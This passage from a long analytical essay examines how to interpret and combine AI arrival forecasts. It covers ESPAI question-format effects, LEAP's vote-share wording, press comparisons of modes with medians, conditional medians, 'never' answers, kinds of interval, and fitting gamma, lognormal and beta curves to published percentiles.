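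Levermore (2023) also doubted that the effect was consistent. He compared ten tasks and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five, transcribing speech, seems to be in the wrong group, because the median chance of it happening within ten years was 65% in the fixed-years format and 50% in the other, which makes the fixed-years forecast earlier.

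### What might cause the difference

Anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer towards it, is one possible explanation, but it fits only some of the answers. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years might take these as a hint about the relevant period, which would make their forecasts later for imminent events and earlier for remote ones. Some forecasts of imminent events were later. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of grouping unfamiliar images into new categories within 6.5 years, while the fixed-years group gave it only a 50% chance within ten. But the fixed-years group's forecasts of remote events were not earlier. It gave a 10% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance.

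Rounding could matter too. Someone who thinks FAOL has a 1% chance within ten years may write 0%, and Adamczewski notes that many respondents gave 0% or 100%. But rounding up to 100% makes a forecast earlier, and more than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. Rounding also can't explain the HLMI medians, because a median of 30% doesn't change when people round 3% down to zero.

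A third possibility is that people in the fixed-probabilities format are reluctant to write very distant years. They don't seem reluctant in general, since the median respondent put the 90% point for FAOL a century away and about 15% put it at least 500 years away. Respondents could also write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, which is what four such entries among 875 people would produce, and four entries are too few to halve a median.

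Others may have skipped the question instead. The most skipped question was the fixed-probabilities one about automating AI researchers, but 90.3% of those who saw it answered. Even if everyone who skipped it had a very late date in mind, including them would only move the median to about the 55th percentile of the answers given.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment that compared these formats using 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds for each. Without bias they would have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who name values start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it, while people who give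 probabilities start from even odds or from the value in the question.

The first group's ranges were too narrow, as outcomes they had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found that asking about fixed values was slightly but consistently more accurate. Neither experiment involved forecasts decades ahead, so the advantage may not apply to AI timelines.

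A tendency to give probabilities closer to 50% would explain the narrow-task results fairly well, because it would lower a 90% chance and leave a 50% chance unchanged. It doesn't explain the HLMI results, because it should have raised the fixed-years group's low probabilities for early dates, but that group gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, compared with about 23% in the other format.

### A survey in which the medians agreed

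Another survey of AI researchers used both formats and didn't find the shift. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. They ran the survey in May 2024 and recruited the researchers from authors at the same venues that the 2023 ESPAI drew from.

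| Group | Fixed dates: chance now, by 2034 and by 2100 | Fixed probabilities: year for 10%, 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1%, 25% and 70% | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| US public | 5%, 30% and 60% | 2030, 2050 and 2075 |

After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats' median dates (*p* = 0.88). The raw answers look less alike. A straight line between the researchers' fixed-date answers reaches 50% around 2071, two decades after the fixed-probabilities median. But the line spans 66 years, and a curve that rises quickly and then levels off could pass through the same points and reach 50% in the 2050s.

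The two formats produced clearly different answers about the tail. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 in one format and a 90% chance in the other, and the public's answers were even further apart. Part of the reason may be that respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, who named years, couldn't choose "never". In a separate question, the researchers' mean probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 29%. Anyone who puts that probability above 10% can't name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that leaving out "never" made the fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier and less reliable.

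Answers from the same kind of researchers about a different event showed no detectable difference at the median, which is a good reason not to apply ESPAI's factor of two to other surveys.

### Whether the 2016 forecasts show which format is better

The obvious test is to wait and see which group was right. In early 2023, about six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore scored its forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so Levermore compared the outcomes with what respondents had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey. Levermore judged that 10 tasks had been achieved, close to the nine or so that the forecasts implied.

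The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both), and making them 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29, so respondents seem to have judged the overall pace about right. They were less impressive at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though only someone who already knew how many would be achieved could have chosen that number.

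Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the years in the fixed-years format had arrived. The result for later forecasts counts only slightly against the fixed-years format, because that format didn't make the task forecasts uniformly later.

The ten-year forecasts reached their end date in 2026, so a direct comparison is now possible. Six tasks are especially useful because the fixed-probabilities group gave each a 90% chance of being achieved within exactly ten years.

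| Task | Chance within 10 years, fixed-years group | Achieved by early 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than those in training | 50% | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Yes |
| Telephone banking | 40% | No |
| Beat top StarCraft players from video of the screen | 70% | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 40% | No |
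| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 55% | No |

If at least three of the last four were feasible by the 2026 deadline, the fixed-probabilities answers have the better Brier score across the six. If at most one was, the fixed-years answers do. If exactly two were, the result depends on which two. Even a clear winner would be weak evidence about HLMI, because forecasts for the next ten years may not test the same skill as forecasts for the next forty.

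### Questions about what a panel will say

A question can also ask forecasters to predict other people's opinions. LEAP, for example, asked what share of its 2030 panelists would choose "rapid" progress from three scenarios. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the average expert's answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected that these figures were the chances that a scenario would be the closest of three to what happens, not that it would happen as described. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed to add that qualification. Bouchard then raised the more fundamental problem that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities.

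By 2 December the institute had changed the wording in both its report and its forum post. In the new wording, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely matches rapid progress. The institute kept the 23% figure but no longer presents it as a probability of rapid progress.

Recovering a probability from it would take two more numbers. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should predict on average is

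*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

which rearranges to

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If someone who answered 23% expected a well-informed panel, with *a* = 90% and *b* = 5%, their answer implies a 21% chance of rapid progress. Raising *b* to 20% reduces that chance to 4%. With *b* still at 5%, lowering *a* to 60% raises it to 33%. LEAP had no questions about *a* or *b*, so nobody can say which conversion is right.

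It is also unclear how many people answered the question as written. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and that one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The new wording describes the question accurately, but some of the answers behind the 23% may still be ordinary probabilities.

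The choice of scenarios may have affected the answers too. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and Bouchard worried that offering nothing slower would push forecasts towards faster progress. Murphy replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Measuring the effect would require a second version of the question with different scenarios. Murphy said LEAP was including tests of framing.

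The institute still had a reasonable motive for asking about a vote, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. XPT faced a similar difficulty with distant events. Hadshar notes that it used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The post on LEAP's error suggests first asking for a plain probability of each scenario, then adding scoreable questions about the panel.

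LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is easier to use because its answers are already probabilities. The same formula works if *s* is the 80% chance that the median expert gives to a majority verdict before 2100, and *a* and *b* are the chances of that verdict with and without AGI. The implied chance of AGI is 86% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, and 82% if *a* is 95% and *b* is 10%. The correction is small enough that someone combining forecasts could reasonably ignore it. The 23% figure for rapid progress doesn't belong in a pool of probabilities.

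### Handling the formats in a combined forecast

AI Impacts averages the formats, which is sensible for anyone who needs a single ESPAI date and has no reason to trust one format more. Adamczewski argues that useful results require some aggregation, but recommends keeping the separate results available. A reader who sees only 2047 won't know that it lies between 2040 and 2057. The narrow confidence band on the published curve doesn't show this range, because it covers only sampling error.

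Comparisons work better when the question formats are kept separate. Samotsvety and Scott Alexander both published years for given probabilities, so the closest match in ESPAI is the fixed-probabilities date of 2040. AI Impacts also matched formats in 2016, when it compared its results with older surveys that had used fixed probabilities. Matching formats helps with trends too. Grace and colleagues tested the change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 within the fixed-probabilities group alone and found it significant (*p* = 0.0001).

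The gap can also be used to measure error, which is probably its most informative use for HLMI. Grace and colleagues treat large framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. Someone combining sources can run the calculation once with each group's curve and report both results. In a plain average of six medians, like the one at the start, replacing 2040 with 2057 moves the result almost three years later. The gap is only a minimum estimate of the error, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

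Most other sources use a single format, so they can't be used to measure how much answers differ between formats. Widening their ranges somewhat is safer than shifting their dates, because the two surveys of AI researchers give conflicting evidence on whether the format changes the median at all.

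## Reading what a reported year or range means

However forecasters answer, they give a spread of possible years, but a headline usually reports only one. That year may be the median, the mode or the mean. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities.

The mode, median and mean of a forecast can be far apart. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. The cumulative probability rises by about 8 percentage points a year before the median and by less than 1 point a year after it, so the mode is almost certainly earlier than mid-2032. The mean is later than the median, since it would be 2035 even if all the probability came as early as the three published points allow. Joining the points with straight lines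 and placing the last 10% at 2085 gives a mean of about 2047.

### The press reports of January 2026

Soon after the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which the Guardian also ran, reports that he did so because AI systems will take longer than he first predicted to code autonomously.

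The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared different statistics. The year in the title *AI 2027* was a mode, and the newspapers had compared it with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. They had also attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. In addition, the Washington Post had compared the old mode with the new medians in one of Kokotajlo's tweets.

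The newspapers reported the direction correctly, since both forecasters' medians had moved later. The size of the move depends on which years are compared. The dates below are for AGI, and by the group's convention, a year without a month means the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Earlier forecast | January 2026 forecast | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
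| Lifland's median with Lifland's median | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The 2027 mode with Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| The 2027 mode with Lifland's median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Comparing a mode with a median adds a year to Kokotajlo's apparent change of mind. Using Lifland's new date by mistake triples it.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* was more careful in one respect, because it told readers that 2027 had been a central estimate and never a certainty. But "central estimate" normally means a median, and when the scenario came out its authors' medians for AGI were already later than 2027.

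The AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility, admitting that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In a comment under its post, one of the authors added that the group had written to every outlet. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

### Years that come from a model or a reconstruction

Running a model once with every input at its median is quick, but the resulting date may not be the model's median. Modellers find the median by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecaster's ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and taking the middle result. The AI Futures Project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

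Suppose a milestone needs enough computing power, enough data and a new algorithm, and each has a median arrival date of 2030. A model run with all three inputs at their medians gives 2030. But if the three are independent, the chance that all of them have arrived by 2030 is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The model's median date for the milestone is the year by which each input has a 79% chance of having arrived, which could be much later. If any one of the three were enough by itself, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 would be 87.5%, and the median would be earlier than 2030.

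The AI Futures Project hasn't always distinguished the terms either. Its December 2025 announcement says that the older model "with median parameters predicted superhuman coder (SC) medians of 2027 to 2028".

A forecaster may then adjust the model's result. Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. A chart of medians would not show this wider distribution.

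Some published medians were reconstructed later. The AI Futures Project's graph of Kokotajlo's forecasts starts with a median of 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Kokotajlo actually gave a 30% chance by 2040 in 2018 and a 40% chance by 2040 in 2020, and the group labels both medians "maybe". The two forecasts also concerned differently worded milestones. The first 20-year drop in the graph is therefore a guess based on a ten-point change in the probability given for 2040.

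### Removing the assumption from LEAP's 2050

LEAP's 2050 is a conditional median, because it assumes that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the median expert gave this removes the assumption:

P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, if before 2100)

Applied to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, this gives the following.

| Year | Chance by then, if before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
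|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, linear interpolation between the years for those two points gives an overall median of about 2057.

The assumption affects late dates more than early ones. The year with a 25% chance moves from 2039 to about 2042. The year with a 75% chance moves from 2065 to the year when the conditional chance is 94%, which the published figures only place between 2065 and 2100. The remaining 20% covers the chance that AGI arrives in the next century, that it never arrives, or that it exists but most of the panel doesn't agree that it does.

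The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%. Their overall median is therefore after 2047, but the institute's post doesn't give the other percentiles needed to narrow it down.

### Why the product is approximate

The "median expert" in these figures is a statistic rather than a particular person. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "the median expert gives an X% chance" to mean the median of all the experts' Xth percentile forecasts. If the institute followed the same practice in 2026, it ranked the experts' answers separately for 2039, 2050, 2065 and the 80%, and a different expert may have been in the middle each time.

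Multiplying two group medians can therefore give a number far from the median of the experts' own products. Here are three invented experts.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and their product is 40%, but the median of the last column is 27%. Expert C doubts that AGI is coming but thinks current methods will produce it soon if they can produce it at all, while expert A is nearly sure of AGI and expects a long wait. If people who doubted AGI this century also gave later conditional dates, everyone would rank the same way on both questions and 40% would be exactly right. Other patterns would put the true median above 40%.

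The conditional median also gives expert C's date as much influence as expert A's, although C thinks the assumed event will probably not happen.

With each expert's own answers, someone could multiply first and take the median afterwards, and could also count the experts who gave AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100. Those experts have no median year this century, however early their conditional dates are. Without those answers, "the late 2050s" is a fairer description of the result than 2057.

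Even so, 2057 fits an average of unconditional forecasts better than 2050 does. With a year added to Kokotajlo's forecast, replacing 2050 with 2057 raises the average of the four forecasts about mostly cognitive work from between 2038 and 2039 to just after 2040. Then using the median of Samotsvety's eight forecasts (2038) instead of their mean (2041) lowers the average to between 2039 and 2040.

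### "Never" and the mean

If there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean arrival date is undefined, because a mean requires a year for every possible outcome and "never" doesn't have one. Treating "never" as infinitely late makes the mean infinite, however small the chance. Leaving it out produces a conditional mean, which assumes that the event happens. If a very late year is substituted for "never", the mean depends largely on which year is chosen.

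Averages across people have the same problem. In Adamczewski's tables of raw ESPAI answers, the median number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 70. About 85% of the answers were 200 years or less, but a few enormous ones pulled the mean up to about 784,000 years.

The published averages from an older survey leave out "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report 170 responses from 2012 and 2013 about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave a year up to 5000, or ticked "never", for when the probability of such machines existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

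The published medians leave out "never" answers. This hardly affects the 50% question, where the median is 2040, because counting the seven "never" answers as later than any year would move the median only to about the 52nd percentile of the years given. For the 90% question, the same change would move it to the 60th percentile, so the published median of 2075 is too early as a summary of everyone who answered. The mean for the 50% question was 2081 even without the "never" answers, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year in the past.

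More respondents may have doubted that high-level machine intelligence would ever arrive than the "never" answers suggest. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only seven respondents (4%) answered "never" when asked for the year by which it would have a 50% chance of existing, but about 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches would contribute most to creating it.

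A median can include "never" answers and still give a year, as long as fewer than half the respondents answer "never" and whoever calculates it ranks those answers last. This is a good reason to use medians for AI timelines, and to count the "never" answers before trusting a published average.

### What other conditions remove

Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", as AI Impacts later did for HLMI. Putting the disrupted futures back takes two more numbers, the chance of a disruption and the chance of the event if one happens:

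P(by *t*) = P(no disruption) × P(by *t*, if no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(by *t*, if disruption)

The 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major disruption, and that it would halve the chance of HLMI by any given year. ESPAI respondents weren't asked for either number. The overall chance by 2047 is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%. If the survey's curve is a straight line between the two published points, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2059, 12 years later. The real curve probably rises faster than that just after 2047, so the delay would be shorter, but it could still be several years.

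Samotsvety made no such assumption, and roughly estimated the effect of one disruption. Its average chance of AGI by 2030 was 31%. In a footnote, the team wrote that AGI would be "roughly 20% more likely" without a crisis between China and Taiwan, though it called this highly uncertain. If that means a fifth more likely, the chance without a crisis was about 37%. The drop from 37% to 31% implies that the forecasters saw at least a one-in-six chance of a crisis in that period. The implied chance is one in six if a crisis would rule out AGI by 2030, and about one in three if it would only halve the chance of AGI.

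Conditions that sound alike can exclude different futures. LEAP's question excludes every future without a panel majority by 2100, whatever the reason, but includes those in which a war only delays AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, which excludes regulation and deliberate pauses. It is unclear whether a government ban on AI research would count as a "major negative disruption" under ESPAI's wording, and respondents may have disagreed about it. No single correction would make all these forecasts comparable, so a combined forecast should list the condition next to each source.

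### Three kinds of interval

Ranges can mislead more than single years, because "interval" can mean one person's uncertainty, the spread of opinion across people, or the sampling error in a group's average.

Lifland thought there was an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between mid-2027 and 2085. That range describes one person's uncertainty, so two forecasters who agreed about everything could both have ranges that wide.

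The band around the published ESPAI curve shows sampling error, which is how much the average curve might have changed if a different set of similar researchers had answered. AI Impacts calculated it with a bootstrap. It drew a random sample of the same size from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, recalculated the average curve, and repeated this many times. The band contains the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

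ESPAI's sample is so large that the 95% band for the average would be narrow however much respondents disagreed. If half of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 had given HLMI a 0% chance of arriving by some year and the other half had given it 100%, the band would extend only about 2.4 percentage points either side of 50%.

Adamczewski replaced this band with one showing the middle half of respondents' curves, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. When the answers about tasks and occupations are combined, the band for full automation runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Some of this spread comes from the questions, since Adamczewski combined both question formats and both definitions. He accepts that a purist might describe expert opinion as unstable rather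 than divided.

The 50%, 80% and 95% confidence intervals in Samotsvety's table measure how much the eight forecasters' answers differed, though many readers would take them for the forecasters' uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Each interval is the mean of the answers plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation, which was about nine years for the medians. The same forecasts give very different 80% ranges for the three kinds of interval.

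| What the range describes | Calculation | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about when AGI arrives | Mean 10% year to mean 90% year | 2026 to 2164 |
| Spread of the forecasters' medians | Mean median ± 1.28 standard deviations | 2030 to 2053 |
| Sampling error in the mean median | Mean median ± 1.28 standard errors | 2037 to 2045 |

(Samotsvety didn't publish the last range. It follows from dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight.)

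The sampling-error range isn't very meaningful because the eight forecasters weren't a random sample of any larger group. Samotsvety warned that forecasters with a particular interest in AI might have been more likely to take part.

Its method also assumes that answers are spread symmetrically around the mean, which is a poor fit for arrival dates. The 95% interval for the year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving runs from 2008 to 2320, so it starts 15 years before the forecasters met. Müller and Bostrom's standard deviations also imply dates in the past. For the 50% question, one standard deviation below the mean of 2081 is 1928.

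LEAP's white paper is unusually clear about these distinctions. Murphy and colleagues report three ranges for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, for which the median forecast was 18%:

- The middle half of the experts' own medians ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement.
- The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which gives an idea of how uncertain individuals were.
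- After fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining them all, the researchers found that the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

The first two ranges are nearly identical only by coincidence. The experts could have agreed on 18% while each remained very unsure, or each could have been confident of a different number. The combined range is wider than either because it includes both the experts' disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty.

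The researchers also measured how much individual uncertainty and disagreement each contribute. The variance of the combined distribution equals the average variance of the individual distributions (individual uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (disagreement). Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance on this question and 49% across all the questions that allowed experts to express it. A range that shows only disagreement therefore leaves out about half the variance. Because width follows the square root of variance, such a range would be roughly 30% too narrow if the distributions had similar shapes. None of these questions asked when AGI will arrive, and the proportions could be different for that question.

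Before converting an interval from one width to another, a reader needs to know what kind it is, because only a forecaster's own percentiles are points on that forecaster's probability distribution. Reading Samotsvety's range of 2030 to 2053 as the 10th and 90th percentiles of arrival would imply a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2053. But the forecasters' average chance of AGI by 2050 was 63%, which leaves 37% for later dates or never.

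## Building a full distribution from two or three percentiles

Sources often publish different percentiles. LEAP and Scott Alexander give the 25th, 50th and 75th, while Samotsvety and Lifland give the 10th, 50th and 90th. Averaging all four 10th percentiles therefore requires numbers that LEAP and Alexander did not give. The usual remedy is to fit a full distribution to each source's points and read the missing percentiles off it.

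Adamczewski points out that full curves are needed even when ESPAI is used alone. Answers to its two question formats can be combined only as complete curves. Successive rounds also refer to different dates, since "within ten years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2033 in the 2023 one.

Three answers give far less detail than a full curve contains, so whoever fits the curve has to supply the rest. ESPAI respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that later represented their opinions.

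### The fitting procedure

Before fitting a distribution, it is worth checking that the published probabilities never fall from one year to a later one. Grace and colleagues dropped 555 answers from 206 people in the 2023 ESPAI because the answers failed this check. Four steps follow the check.

1. Choose a starting date, normally the elicitation date, and turn each published year into a number of years after it. The curve is at 0% on that date, because the forecaster knows the event hasn't happened yet.
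2. Choose a family of curves, such as the gamma or the lognormal.
3. Choose a loss function, which is a formula for how badly a curve misses the published points, and have a computer find the member of the family with the smallest loss.
4. Read off the missing percentiles, and compare the curve with the percentiles that the source did publish.

The gamma and lognormal distributions both start at zero, have a long tail of late dates, and have two parameters. A gamma curve's density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* stretches it. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. The main alternative is interpolation, which draws a line or a smooth curve through every published point without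 forcing the forecast into a standard shape.

A curve with more parameters can fit more closely, but it needs more percentiles. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu describe how economists commonly forecast GDP growth by estimating four percentiles and then fitting a skewed-t curve, which has four parameters. Most AI timelines include three percentiles at most, too few to determine all four parameters.

Three loss functions appear in work on AI timelines. In these formulas, *p* is a published probability, *q* is the probability the curve gives for the same year, *t* is the published number of years, and *T* is the number of years the curve gives for the same probability. Each sum runs over the published points.

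| Loss function | Formula | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in probability | Σ(*p* − *q*)² | ESPAI |
| Squared error in years | Σ(*t* − *T*)² | LEAP |
| Log loss | −Σ[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)] | Adamczewski, as a correction to ESPAI |

If a curve can pass through every point, all three formulas select it. Otherwise, the formulas differ in which point the selected curve misses.

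### Converting quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065

In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the arrival of AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Those dates are 13, 24 and 39 years after 2026.

A normal curve is the easiest to fit. Its quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median, and its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.282 away. The first and third quartiles here are 26 years apart, so the standard deviation is 26 ÷ 1.349, or 19.3 years. The 80% range is then 2050 ± 24.7 years, or 2025 to 2075. This can't be right, because the range starts before the survey began, and the curve gives an 11% chance that AGI had already arrived by 2026.

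Fitting a lognormal uses the same calculation on the logarithms of the values. The natural logarithms of 13, 24 and 39 are 2.565, 3.178 and 3.664, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is (3.664 − 2.565) ÷ 1.349, or 0.814.

10th percentile: *e*^(3.178 − 1.282 × 0.814) ≈ 8.5 years, or 2034

90th percentile: *e*^(3.178 + 1.282 × 0.814) ≈ 68 years, or 2094

The starting date matters a great deal here. Taking logarithms of the calendar years themselves would give 2025 to 2075 again, because a lognormal that starts in the year 0 is almost the same as a normal curve by 2050.

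This lognormal also puts LEAP's 75% point in 2068 instead of 2065. A lognormal can match all three quartiles only if the median wait is the geometric mean of the other two, but √(13 × 39) is 22.5 years and LEAP's median is 24. Using a different spread on each side of the median fixes this. The wait grows by a factor of 39/24 from the median to the upper quartile. On a log scale, the 90th percentile is 1.9 times as far from the median as the upper quartile is (1.282 ÷ 0.674), so it comes after 24 × (39/24)^1.9 years, or about 60. Below the median the factor is 24/13, which puts the 10th percentile at 24 ÷ (24/13)^1.9 years, or about 7.5.

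| Curve | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance by 2030 | Chance after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2025 to 2075 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal | 2034 to 2094 | 1% | 8% |
| Lognormal, bent at the median | 2033 to 2086 | 2% | 6% |
| Gamma | 2033 to 2083 | 4% | 4% |
| Beta, ending in 2100 | 2032 to 2077 | 7% | 0% |
| Straight lines, ending in 2100 | 2031 to 2086 | 8% | 0% |

The gamma and beta curves minimise squared error in years, and neither misses a quartile by more than half a year. The beta suits this question because it has a limit at both ends, and under the question's assumption nothing can happen after 2100, so the last column should be zero. For LEAP's other questions, Murphy and colleagues likewise fit a beta when an answer has two limits and a gamma when it has one. They fit a curve to each expert's answers rather than to the group's medians, so they might have found a different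 range from 2032 to 2077.

The five curves other than the normal agree to within about three years at every quartile. They differ more outside the quartiles, even though they are all based on the same published expert answers. Their 90th percentiles range from 2077 to 2094, and the chance of arrival by 2030 ranges from 1% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues warn that their curves may be less reliable below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where they have to extrapolate.

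All these numbers assume arrival before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the beta curve's 7% for 2030 becomes about 5% overall. A full curve also gives the year when the overall probability reaches 75%. The quartiles alone place that year only between 2065 and 2100. The beta curve puts it in 2082 and the gamma in 2092, while the lognormal puts it in 2110, ten years after the question's cut-off.

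### How badly a gamma can fit one person

For ESPAI, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points by minimising squared error in probability. A gamma has only two parameters, so it can match any two points but generally not three. Adamczewski checked the curves against the answers and found the median fit acceptable. In the worst cases, the curve passed through the 50% point and either the 10% or the 90% point, but missed the remaining one badly.

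One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave it just over 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were about 7,000 to 1, although the two probabilities look fairly close on a chart. Fitting the curve reduced the chance that the event would take longer than 150 years from 10% to just under 0.02%.

This happens because the loss function, squared error, penalizes a ten-point miss equally anywhere on the curve, whether it turns 50% into 60% or 90% into nearly 100%. Log loss, measured relative to a perfect fit, penalizes the miss near 100% over 25 times as much as the other. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma distributions with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared, although the curves still couldn't pass through all three points. He then used "flexible" distributions of his own, which interpolate smoothly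 and match every answer exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.

Changing the loss function made almost no difference to the combined ESPAI curve, and replacing the gamma distributions with exact fits made only slightly more. Using two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, also had little effect. Adamczewski still prefers the exact fits because he thinks a curve should at least agree with what the person said.

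He suggests that the result holds because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it, since some of the errors were biased in one direction. Part of the explanation may be that ESPAI averages probabilities. The 777-fold error in odds is only a ten-point error in probability. By his informal count, over 15% of the fits were extremely poor. If 15% of respondents' curves were all ten points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

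The finding is no reason to trust dates far beyond the respondents' answers. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 80% in 2843, though half the respondents answered no questions about years after 2073.

### One forecaster and two points

With only one forecaster, a bad fit can't be averaged out with other curves. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that transformative AI had "more than a 10% chance" of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In a January 2023 review of timelines, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, fitted a gamma distribution to the 2060 and 2100 points but not the 2036 one. The fitted curve reached 10% in 2024.

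Epoch's curve gives 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050. A gamma curve of this shape flattens as it rises, so it must give at least 30% by 2036. That is consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10%", which has no upper limit, but someone who believed the probability was at least 30% would probably not have described it that way.

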